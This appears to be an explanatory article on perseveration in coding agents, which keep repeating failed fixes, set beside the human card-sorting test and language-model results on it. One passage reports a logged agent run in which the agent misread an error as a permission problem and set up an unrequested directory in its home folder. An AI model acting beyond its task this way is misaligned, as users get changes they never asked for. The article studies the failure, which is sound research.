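# Perseveration in coding agents: repeating failed strategies after explicit negative feedback

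## What it means for a coding agent to perseverate

A coding agent perseverates when it continues a strategy after receiving negative feedback on it. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it stops or its budget runs out. The term "perseveration" comes from clinical research on people. Researchers who study agents more often use terms like "loops", "repetition" or "getting stuck".

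For example, suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a small billing program in which a test expects an invoice total of 19.98 but gets 19.97. The agent opens the function `line_total`, attributes the error to missing rounding, and changes the return value to `round(price * qty, 2)`. It runs the test, which fails with the same two numbers. It then changes the line to `float(f"{price * qty:.2f}")`, which also rounds to two places and returns the same value, and the test fails again. The error comes from an outdated tax rate in a settings file that the agent has not opened.

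### The agent loop

Every round of such a session follows the same steps, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model uses this prompt as its context and produces either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness carries out the request, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

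In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) writes one round as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), where C is the context, a is the action, o is the resulting observation, and ⊕ means appending. Almost every agent framework appends the action verbatim, so when the billing agent chooses its second edit, its context contains the first edit followed by the test failure. The full record of actions and feedback in a run is called its trajectory.

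The harness also influences whether an agent perseverates. Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter list of items representing it, so an early failure may remain only in condensed form. A harness can also add text. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model inspects the trajectory at fixed intervals. If it detects a loop, the harness inserts guidance to try something else. The same model may therefore repeat itself under one harness and change course under another, so a measured rate of perseveration applies to the model and harness together.

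### Three levels of sameness

A coding agent perseverates only if the feedback bears on its strategy and its next action continues that strategy. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feedback blindness" for a closely related behavior, in which an agent regenerates an earlier plan without regard to the tool results. Whether a new plan counts as the earlier one depends on how closely an observer compares the two.

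At the narrowest level, the new action is identical in text to one that failed. A program can detect this without judgement. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetitive action when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses snapshots of runs in which an agent has already repeated an ineffective action, and tests whether the agent repeats it again. In the extreme condition, the snapshot contains six repeats and the test is whether a seventh follows. Neither method would flag the billing session, because the second edit differs in text from the first.

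Those edits are the same fix reworded. To catch such cases, a researcher needs a rule for which differences to ignore. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) counts `pytest tests/foo/test_bar.py` and `python -m django test foo.test_bar` as the same test, although the commands share little text. Nanda and colleagues include "same or similar" tool calls in their definition of an infinite loop and leave the decision to a language model classifier. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* also compares the agent's written reasoning between steps and labels it stagnant when a measure of textual overlap exceeds 75%.

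The widest level covers a new fix based on the same wrong diagnosis. Suppose the billing agent leaves `line_total` alone, rounds the grand total in another file, and then converts all prices to a decimal type. These edits have different effects, but both assume a rounding error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from plain repetition in its annotations of failed runs on terminal tasks. Its categories include "keeps repeating the same approach" and "repairs the wrong problem", in which each repair is plausible by itself but aims at the wrong cause.

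In one logged run, an agent kept acting on a wrong diagnosis. It had to set up a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and got the message `sudo: not found`, which means only that the program `sudo` is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It moved the work to `/tmp` and then to its home directory, where it set all the access rules, though nobody had asked for a directory there. We know its second command had already created the right directory because the shell could reach the part that raised the error only if the part before it had succeeded.

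Identifying perseveration takes more judgement at wider levels. One failed test does not refute a diagnosis, since the agent may have had the right idea and carried it out badly. A second attempt under the same diagnosis can therefore be reasonable even when a fifth would not be. In the billing session, the unchanged 19.97 is strong evidence against a rounding error in `line_total` and weaker evidence against one elsewhere.

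### Retries, text loops and lack of ability

Repeating the same action is sometimes the right response to a failure. A dropped connection or an overloaded service often recovers without help, and Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, recommends repeating the request, immediately or after a delay, up to a set number of attempts. It advises against this for long-lasting faults and for errors in a program's own logic. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives examples from agents' tools. After an HTTP 503 error from a data service, a retry may work. An edit that fails because the text to replace is empty needs different arguments. After an HTTP 403 error caused by a missing access token, the agent should stop and tell the user. A retry is justified, rather than perseverative, when there is a reason to expect a different result. The billing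 agent has no such reason, because its second edit computes the same number and the test has not changed.

Agents also make the opposite error of not retrying after a temporary failure. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made actions fail at random 15% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately, so a score that counted every repetition as an error would rate it as flawless on this test. Smaller models in general dropped correct hypotheses after a chance failure. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), 24 runs by two models first encountered an injected temporary fault in the file editor. Ten of them escalated the problem instead of continuing. Four retried the editor, and all four produced a patch.

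Language models can also repeat themselves without any feedback. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that write long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most probable continuation, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that had served as its teacher. No test or user interrupts such a response, so the model has no outside evidence to disregard. Gumaan makes the same distinction, noting that in an agent loop the error message competes with the tendency to repeat, and that it is an open question which has the stronger effect. One trace from Pipis and colleagues is a borderline case. The model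 derived a contradiction, restarted its analysis, then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times, so it had evidence against its working, but only from its own text.

Perseveration is harder to distinguish from plain lack of ability. An agent without the necessary knowledge may try five unrelated strategies and fail at each without perseverating. Zhao and colleagues distinguish errors in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it already had from errors in which it lacked the knowledge or skill. This distinction is useful, though a real log can contain both kinds of error. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, an agent made eight failed attempts to run one test from Django, a web framework, repeatedly using a command that could not find the module. It then inspected the project's test structure and found its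 custom test runner. The paper attributes the failures to a gap in knowledge about the repository, but the agent was able to close that gap and did so only after the eighth failure.

### The clinical word

*We Move or Are We Moved?*, a review of involuntary and partly voluntary movements, traces the term "perseveration" to Neisser in 1895 and notes that researchers still disagree about how to classify the behaviour. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* lists three clinical types (recurrent, stuck-in-set and continuous) and reports that perseveration is frequent in patients with brain damage. Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, also apply the term to rats and monkeys, using it to mean the inappropriate repetition or maintenance of an activity or an abstract rule.

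For a coding agent, too, "perseveration" names a pattern of behaviour, without implying that the model has anything like a damaged brain or shares the human mechanism. Even among animals, one pattern can have several causes. Nilsson and colleagues point out that after a rule reverses, an animal may fail because it still approaches the option that used to bring a reward, or because it still avoids the option that previously did not. Similarly, a billing agent may stay with rounding because the model strongly favours it, or because the model gives every alternative very little chance.

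### How a model arrives at its next action

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the model continues with "all the" in about 34% of cases (0.44 × 0.77). A command or an edit is also a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the context and the tokens before it. Gumaan uses the equivalent sum of logarithms, log π(a | C) = Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | C, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), where π is the model's probability, a is the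 command or edit, and C is the context.

A failed test only adds text to the model's context. The new text changes the probabilities of the next action but not the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. The procedure does not rule out repeating the action that just failed. The agent switches if the new context makes another strategy more probable than the old one, or if random sampling happens to select an alternative.

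### How outcome rewards change the probabilities

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. With an outcome reward, a checker scores only the final result of the model's attempt at a task, for instance +1 if all tests pass and −1 if any fails. The training algorithm then makes the sampled tokens more probable after a +1 and less probable after a −1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how each update affects the alternatives. Suppose the billing model gives a rounding edit a probability of 0.60, opening the settings file 0.30 and asking the user 0.10, and treat each action as a single token. If the model samples the rounding edit and receives −1, one update of unit size under the paper's formula lowers the edit's probability to 0.50 and raises the others to 0.38 and 0.11. Most of the freed probability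 goes to the alternative that was already more probable. After a +1, the rounding edit rises to 0.69 and both alternatives become less probable, even if one of them would also have worked.

Zhu and colleagues tested rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones separately on mathematics problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers, it became more accurate on a single try. Its answers also became less varied, and with more than eight tries per problem it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training only on penalties for wrong answers kept the variety close to that of the untrained model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concluded that correct samples sharpen existing patterns and incorrect samples promote exploration, but its experiments did not include code agents. A model with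 less varied answers has fewer alternatives when its preferred one fails. This is a reason to suspect that outcome rewards encourage perseveration, though varying separate answers is different from changing strategy after a failed test.

The next questions are how to measure switching and how outcome rewards affect it. Exact matching misses reworded versions of the same fix, while counting all repetitions penalises sound retries. The effect of outcome rewards may depend on the form of training. In single-turn reinforcement learning, the model gives one answer per problem and sees no feedback before the reward, so it never practises responding to a failure. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, it acts, sees feedback and acts again before the reward arrives. In the simplest version, every token of the attempt then receives the same score. If a run repeats a useless edit four times and passes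 on the fifth try, training makes the four repeats more probable along with the fix. If the run repeats the edit until its budget is gone, training makes the repeats less probable.

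## The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in people

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people switch rules, and it avoids both problems with counting repetitions in an agent's log. The experimenter decides when a rule stops working, so the scorer knows whether a repeat was justified. Each choice can also show which rule the person followed, even if it looks nothing like the previous one. Grant and Berg devised the test in 1948 to study abstract reasoning and how people adapt to changing conditions (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009, *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment*). Kolb's *Brenda Milner* (2022) describes it as a human version of reversal learning, in which an animal learns a rule that suddenly changes. Clinicians later used the test to look for frontal lobe damage, and researchers have since given versions of it to language models.

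### The cards and the hidden rule

Four key cards in front of the person show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person takes cards from a deck of 128 and places each one under a key card. A card with four green crosses goes under the green stars by colour, under the yellow crosses by shape, and under the blue circles by number. The examiner does not say which rule applies and answers each choice only with "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct choices in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends when the person has completed six such runs or used all the cards.

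Some cards in the original deck match a key card in two ways. A card with two blue circles, for example, shares both colour and shape with the key card showing four blue circles. If the person places it there and hears "correct", the person doesn't learn which of the two rules is correct, and the examiner doesn't learn which one the person used. According to Nelson's *A Modified Card Sorting Test Sensitive to Frontal Lobe Defects*, these ambiguities limited the test's use in research, and many older patients found the test too difficult and distressing. Nelson therefore devised a simpler version. The version that Caso and Cooper (2020) describe in *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* keeps only the 24 cards that match a different key card under each rule, and people are told the three possible rules in advance.

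### Scoring a short run

The run below uses only unambiguous cards. Trial 1 is the person's tenth correct colour match, and the rule then changes to shape.

| Trial | Card | Placed under | Rule followed | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four green crosses | Two green stars | Colour | Correct | |
| 2 | One blue star | Four blue circles | Colour | Incorrect | Other error |
| 3 | Two red circles | One red triangle | Colour | Incorrect | Perseverative error |
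| 4 | Three green triangles | Three yellow crosses | Number | Incorrect | Other error |
| 5 | One yellow circle | Four blue circles | Shape | Correct | |
| 6 | Two blue crosses | Two green stars | Number | Incorrect | Set-loss error |

Caso and Cooper count an error as perseverative if it fits the previously successful rule and follows negative feedback. Trial 3 meets both conditions. Trial 2 also follows the colour rule, but the person had no sign yet that colour had stopped working. Trial 4 is a reasonable guess, because no feedback had counted against number. In trial 6 the person drops a rule that has just succeeded, which is a set-loss error. Caso and Cooper also score integration errors, in which a person changes rule after negative feedback but picks one that feedback from one trial earlier had ruled out.

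In *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience*, Faerman and Spiegel (2021) define a perseverative error differently, as any incorrect response that would have been correct under the previous rule. Under this definition, trial 2 also counts. They also report perseverative responses, which include correct ones. For example, with the original deck, a person who still sorts by colour can place the two blue circles correctly under the shape rule. Two laboratories can therefore score the same run differently.

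### Why the number of chances matters

A person can make a perseverative error only after negative feedback and a set-loss error only after positive feedback. *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks* (Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke, 2023) therefore divides the number of errors of each kind by the number of trials on which that error was possible. In the run above, the person made one error of each kind. Perseverative errors were possible on trials 3, 4 and 5, so their rate is 1/3. Set-loss errors were possible on trials 2 and 6, so their rate is 1/2.

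The number and rate of perseverative errors can rank people differently. Suppose one person makes 4 perseverative errors in 10 chances and another makes 8 in 40. The second person makes twice as many errors but at half the rate (0.2 against 0.4). The same problem arises with coding agents, since an agent whose first fix works has no chance to perseverate.

### Milner's frontal patients

Brenda Milner, a neuropsychologist in Montreal, gave the test to patients before and after surgeons removed part of their brain, often to treat epilepsy. She relied on the surgeons' drawings to know which tissue was missing, because brain scans did not yet exist. According to Nyhus and Barceló's summary of her 1963 report, 18 patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, made more perseverative errors than patients with damage elsewhere. The groups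 did not differ significantly in their other errors. Milner concluded that the patients with dorsolateral damage completed fewer categories because they perseverated, not because they were easily distracted.

Comparing patients before and after surgery strengthens this conclusion. Kolb reports that the dorsolateral patients' impairment was small and not statistically significant before surgery, but severe afterwards. Differences in who was in each group cannot explain this change. The frontal patients also had normal intelligence scores, so low general ability is unlikely to explain their impairment.

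Milner and her colleagues saw related behaviour in other tasks. In one, people had to find a hidden path across a board of nail heads. A counter clicked loudly at every wrong move, and they then had to go back one step. Frontal patients broke the rules of this task far more often than other people, despite this immediate feedback. In another task, people had five minutes to invent abstract drawings. One frontal patient produced four similar drawings in several minutes. When the examiner encouraged her to draw something else, she drew three stick drawings, which the instructions did not allow.

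### Later doubts about frontal damage

The studies that Nyhus and Barceló review do not support researchers' long-held view that perseverative errors are a specific sign of frontal damage. Before Milner's work, Teuber and colleagues tested 60 men with war wounds and found more errors in those with damage towards the back of the brain. Corcoran and Upton found in 1993 that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, made more perseverative errors than frontal patients. Axelrod and colleagues compared 343 patients in 1996 and found no difference in perseverative errors between frontal, non-frontal, mixed and diffuse damage.

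Frontal patients still make more perseverative errors on average than patients with damage elsewhere, according to a meta-analysis of 42 studies by Demakis. But the test is poor at diagnosing individuals. When Anderson and colleagues used it to classify patients in 1991, they got only 62% right. Nyhus and Barceló conclude that the test depends on a wide network of brain areas, although switching rules may require an intact dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

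Perseveration also explains only part of the frontal patients' poor scores. Barceló and Knight reported in 2002 that these patients make random errors as well. A similar mixture occurs in Parkinson's disease. According to Caso and Cooper, patients made more perseverative and set-loss errors than healthy people of the same age, but no more integration errors. They held on to rules that had failed and also dropped rules that worked, which a low total score would not show.

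### Three clinical types

Perseveration on the card-sorting test is only one of the forms that clinicians see. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* defines the three types named earlier:

- **Recurrent:** the person repeats an earlier response to a new stimulus. Patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, do this more often than healthy people.
- **Continuous:** the person prolongs a current action beyond its proper end. Eight of 15 patients in the drawing study gave human figures extra fingers, which the paper treats as a possible case.
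- **Stuck-in-set:** the person inappropriately maintains an activity or a type of response. This form is frequent in Parkinson's disease.

A repeated debugging strategy most resembles the stuck-in-set type. A card sorter who keeps sorting by colour may choose the blue circles, then the red triangle, then the green stars. The billing agent in the earlier example may edit three different files while still assuming a rounding error. An agent that sends an identical command again looks more like recurrent perseveration, and a model caught in a loop of text looks more like the continuous type.

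### Failed inhibition and habit

One explanation of perseveration is failed inhibition. On this account, negative feedback normally suppresses the choice that led to it, and a person perseverates when the suppression is too weak. Another is habit, where a situation triggers the response the person has practised in it, whatever the outcome. Kopp and colleagues tested both explanations using a regularity they call the error-suppression effect.

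Suppose a person sorts a green card by colour, presses the button for the green stars, and is told to switch rules. Sorting the next card by colour again is a perseverative error. If that card is also green, the person makes this error by choosing the same key card and pressing the same button. If it is blue, the error involves a different key card and button. People make the first kind of error, which repeats the whole response, less often than the second. The research group first saw this effect in neurology patients and later in healthy volunteers.

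In each of their three studies, Kopp and colleagues analysed data from 40 healthy students. The students knew the three rules and knew that the correct one would change from time to time. In the standard arrangement of Study 1, they made perseverative errors on 5.1% of possible trials when the error repeated the previous response and on 8.1% when it did not.

Study 1 tested inhibition by moving the key cards to random positions on every trial, so the same feature, such as green, could return with a different button, or the same button with a different feature. If inhibition attaches to a feature or to a button press, repeating that one element should reduce errors. The study found substantial evidence against both effects, with Bayes factors of 0.26 for the feature alone and 0.19 for the button alone. A Bayes factor expresses how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another,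 and values below 1/3 count as substantial evidence against an effect.

The students had therefore learned something about the combination of feature and response. Study 2 tested whether they had linked the feature to the button or to a place on the screen. A tone before each card signalled which of two button layouts to use. The effect appeared again when the layout stayed the same (5.5% against 7.9%), but disappeared when the layout changed so that the same key card required a different button.

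A simple habit cannot explain this pattern. If people had only learned to link green with a button, they would be more likely to repeat that response when green came back, and so would make more perseveration errors. Kopp and colleagues propose that people also store the outcome, for instance "green, inside-left button, switch", and so remember that the choice failed when the same combination returns. Kopp and colleagues call this goal-directed control, because the response depends on its expected result. On other trials, people have only the latest feedback to rely on.

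In Study 3, tones told the students which hand to use. The effect persisted when the hand changed (5.7% against 8.7%, Bayes factor 102). The stored response must therefore be something more abstract than a finger movement, such as a choice of position.

The support for this theory is moderate. The Bayes factors were only 3 to 8 in the standard arrangements of the three studies, and Kopp and colleagues built the theory after seeing the data. The participants were healthy students who rarely perseverated, and the results don't rule out habit in severe cases. Kopp and colleagues suggest measuring the effect in individuals as Δ = (pₙ − pᵣ)/(pₙ + pᵣ), where pᵣ is the error rate when the response repeats and pₙ is the rate when it does not. With the averages from Study 1, Δ is 0.030/0.132, or about 0.23. A patient who perseverates on every trial has pₙ = pᵣ = 1 and so a Δ of 0, which they interpret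 as complete dominance of habit.

The students avoided an old rule more successfully when it called for the same response than when it called for a new one, so counting only exact repeats would have missed the more frequent kind of error. Counts of perseveration in agents could have the same problem.

### Neglect of the new rule

A person may also fail to switch because they have learned to ignore the feature the new rule uses. After sorting by colour for many trials, someone may be ready to give up colour when number becomes the rule, yet still pay no attention to number. Psychologists call this learned irrelevance. The ordinary card-sorting test does not cleanly separate it from perseveration, because every card shows both the old sorting feature and the new one.

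Owen, Roberts and colleagues (1993), in *Contrasting mechanisms of impaired attentional set-shifting in patients with frontal lobe damage*, separated the two by removing one of them at the moment of the switch. People saw two patterns on a screen, chose one, and read "correct" or "wrong". After six correct choices in a row, the task moved on to its next stage. At the critical stage there were two conditions:

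- **Perseveration condition:** the old relevant feature, for example shape, stayed on the screen. A completely new feature, such as whether the figures were filled in, replaced the one that people had learned to ignore and became the rule. Nobody had any reason to neglect the new feature, so a failure meant that shape still held the person's attention.
- **Learned-irrelevance condition:** the old relevant feature, for example colour, disappeared. The feature that people had learned to ignore, for example number, became the rule. Nobody could continue with colour, so a failure meant that the person still neglected number.

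The 18 patients with frontal surgery made more errors than the 25 healthy controls in the perseveration condition but performed normally in the learned-irrelevance condition. The 23 Parkinson's patients who took L-dopa, a drug that replaces missing dopamine, made more errors than the controls only in the learned-irrelevance condition. The 26 Parkinson's patients who had not yet received medication did worse than the controls in both conditions. All three patient groups performed normally at an earlier stage in which the patterns changed but the relevant feature stayed the same, so a general learning difficulty does not explain the results.

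The opposite patterns are good evidence that failed switching has two separate causes. If one condition were simply harder, every impaired group should have done worse on it. The evidence on medication is weaker. Owen and colleagues suggest that L-dopa protects patients from perseveration, but they compared separate groups, and the medicated group had more severe symptoms.

Researchers sometimes try to separate the causes without changing the task by counting early errors as perseveration and late errors as trouble learning the new rule. Nilsson and colleagues argue that this does not work because the formerly correct and formerly incorrect options both remain available throughout, so attraction to the first and avoidance of the second can affect early and late choices alike. Experiments that replace one of the options separate the causes more clearly, but their results conflict. In many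 animal studies the previously unrewarded option influenced learning more, while other studies found the opposite. Nilsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in species, stimuli and the amount of training.

Their review also mentions that patients with schizophrenia who switched poorly between features could improve when researchers prompted them to put their decisions into words. Some failures to switch may therefore depend on verbal ability as well as on attention to the old or new rule.

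### Perseveration from limited capacity

The explanations so far treat perseveration as a fault in some process. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, derives it from a limit on memory that would apply to any person or machine. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy with a different response for every situation takes more memory to store than one that responds in much the same way everywhere. Gershman measures this memory requirement as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much knowing the situation reveals about the action. If the action is always the same, the mutual information is zero.

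He then asks which policy earns the most reward without exceeding a fixed limit on this cost. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + log P(a)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward, and P(a) is how often the person chooses the action across all situations. The symbol ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The weight of expected reward, β, rises with the capacity available. Since exp(log P(a)) equals P(a), the formula multiplies each action's past frequency by a factor that depends on its expected reward.

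Suppose a person can choose an old action or a new one, and four of their last five choices were the old action, so P is 0.8 for the old action and 0.2 for the new one. The situation has changed, and the old action now earns 0 while the new one earns 1. With β = 1, the old action gets a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 and the new one 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54. The person repeats the old action with probability 0.80/1.34, or about 60%, despite knowing that the other is better. If both actions had been equally frequent, the probability would be 27%. With β = 3, the weight of the new action rises to about 4.02, and the probability of repeating the old one falls to 17%.

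In this account, a person can know that an action is worse and still choose it most of the time. They have learned from the feedback, but their choice depends too little on expected reward compared with how often they chose each action before. Gershman and Lai (2021) describe the resulting behaviour as a tendency to apply the same policy across situations regardless of the reward.

Gershman tested the formula on two existing datasets. In the first, 91 people learned which action earned a reward for each of three or six images. In the second, 1,000 people played an online game in which they switched between two tasks. The theory predicted people's average rewards from the complexity of their policies, and these predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.91 and 0.96. The theory also predicts that log P(a) has a weight of 1. When Gershman let this weight vary, 89% of the estimates in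 the first dataset and 96% in the second fell between 0.5 and 1.5.

However, people with the simplest policies earned less than the theory's optimum and tended to perseverate more than the theory predicts, so limited capacity is not a complete explanation even in these tasks. Card sorting also differs from both tasks because the images and the game showed people what situation they were in, whereas a card sorter has to infer the current rule from feedback. The formula describes only the choice made after that inference, not how the person infers the rule.

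### Sensitivity to reward and punishment

The sequential learning model, which Bishara and colleagues introduced in 2010, describes how feedback changes a card sorter's attention to each rule. It starts with attention weights for colour, shape and number that add up to 1. After each trial the weights move towards a signal, which contains only the rules consistent with the latest feedback:

- after "correct", new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × signal;
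- after "incorrect", new weights = (1 − p) × old weights + p × signal.

Reward sensitivity r and punishment sensitivity p both lie between 0 and 1. Researchers estimate them for each person by finding the values that best predict that person's sequence of choices.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for colour, 0.1 for shape and 0.1 for number, and the person sorts an unambiguous card by colour and hears "incorrect". This rules out colour, so the signal is 0 for colour and 0.5 for each of the others. With p = 0.9, the weight of colour falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With p = 0.2, it falls only to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the person chooses rules in proportion to their weights, the chance of a perseverative error on the next card is 8% with p = 0.9 and 64% with p = 0.2. Another parameter of the model controls how consistently choices follow the weights.

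Reward sensitivity (r) affects how firmly a person keeps the new rule after finding it. Suppose shape has a weight of 0.46 and the person hears "correct" after sorting by shape. With r = 0.9, the weight rises to about 0.95. With r = 0.2, it rises only to about 0.57, and the person may well drop the rule on the next card, which is a set-loss error. The two parameters can separate people who hold on to failed rules from people who never settle on a good one.

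A high p helps on this test because the examiner's feedback is always accurate, but it would be a disadvantage where actions sometimes fail by chance, as in *ScrambleToolBench*.

Bishara and colleagues found that people with substance dependence shifted their attention more slowly after punishment and chose less consistently than healthy people. But their model has no separate term for a tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, so a person with this tendency could receive a low estimate of p despite learning normally from negative feedback.

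Models of reversal learning, a simpler task in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places, can include that term. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* calls it "stickiness" and estimates it alongside separate learning rates for reward and punishment. *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder* reports that people with the disorder had a lower learning rate from punishment than the control group, but found no detectable difference in their tendency to repeat a choice regardless of outcome. The difference in learning rate was small and uncertain (−0.055, 95% interval −0.103 to −0.004).

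## Card-sorting and tool-switching tests given to language models

Researchers who gave the card-sorting test to language models in 2025 reached opposite conclusions within a few months. In one study the models scored far below people and kept sorting by old rules, while in others they matched or beat people. Most of this conflict comes from differences in how the models took the test.

### Scores below human level

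de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model sorted 102 items described in words, such as "two red circles", by replying with the number of one of four options. The next message told it whether the answer was correct. The rule changed every 10 to 15 items. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, the researchers ran the test with 30 versions of the prompt.

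The models were correct on 27% to 44% of items. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and healthy adults score 70% to 80%. Perseverative errors, which fit the previous rule, made up 31% to 50% of all answers. People usually need about two trials to find a new rule. With more exposure to a rule, the models' accuracy did not rise and their perseverative errors did not fall. All six models became less accurate over the whole conversation.

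This looks like severe perseveration, but it may not be, because the rule changed on a schedule. In the original test, the rule changes only after the person has found it. Here, a model that never found the first rule could still make errors that happened to match it.

### Scores at human level

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 people. The test had 64 trials, and the rule changed after ten correct choices in a row. The models saw the cards either as text or as images, and either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. Each model took each version ten times. The averages for the text versions were:

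| Participant | Reply | Categories completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 0.3 | 11.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning first | 4.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Answer only | 0.4 | 10.1 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reasoning first | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answer only | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reasoning first | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
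| People | | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

With reasoning, the models performed about as well as people. Without it, they rarely completed a single category.

Counts of perseverative errors can understate or overstate perseveration. When the models saw images and answered directly, they completed only 0.1 to 0.2 categories on average but made just 1.7 to 6.2 perseverative errors, fewer than people did, because they had seldom found a rule to persist with. Hao and colleagues also count the unavoidable first error after each rule change as perseverative. Claude with reasoning completed five categories and so met five rule changes, which account for about five of its 6.3 perseverative errors.

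The models might also have memorised the test from their training data. To check this, Hao and colleagues recast it as a task about alien planetary systems, with types of orbit, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were much the same, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores.

A month later, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 120 people. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The researchers also fitted the sequential learning model. All five language models had a higher punishment sensitivity p than people, so they responded more strongly to negative feedback on this measure.

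Yet every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the reverse. The two findings are compatible. A player who abandons a rule after a single error still makes one perseverative error per change, because the first error after each change fits the old rule. The player then chooses between the two remaining rules and picks the wrong one half the time, which adds an average of half an error of another kind. No player can average fewer errors. A high proportion of perseverative errors can therefore be a sign of very few errors overall.

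### A rate based on eliminated rules

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, use a measure that leaves out the unavoidable errors. Their perseverative-response rate is

PR = (turns on which the model follows an eliminated rule) / (turns on which at least one rule is eliminated).

A rule counts as eliminated once feedback since the last change has shown it to be wrong. In the six-trial run scored in the previous section, feedback on trial 2 eliminates colour and feedback on trial 4 eliminates number. The person follows an eliminated rule on trials 3 and 6, two of the four trials where this was possible, so PR is 0.5. The stricter rate for the same run was 1/3 because on trial 6 the person returned to number, which was an earlier wrong guess, not the previous rule. PR thus includes some errors that other researchers score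 as losing the set.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models that reason before answering. The easy version had three possible rules, and the hard version added the card's background colour as a fourth. With text cards, seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, had a PR of at most 0.027 in the easy version and 0.009 in the hard one. Their overall scores were close to those of 11 people who took the same test. The other three models did worse. Qwen3-VL-235B had a PR of 0.73 in the easy version and 0.51 in the hard one, while GLM-4.5V's PR rose from 0.02 to 0.68.

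Some models that had done well with text had high rates with images. In the hard version, o4-mini went from 0 with text to 0.35 with images and Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.01 to 0.42, while GPT-5 stayed at 0. The logic of the test was the same in both formats, so these models could evidently drop a failed rule, but a model that misreads a card may accidentally choose an option that fits an eliminated rule. Hao and colleagues' results also suggest that misreading matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified every feature of their cards correctly and completed 4.8 categories with images and reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made some errors describing the cards and completed 2.5 and 2.9.

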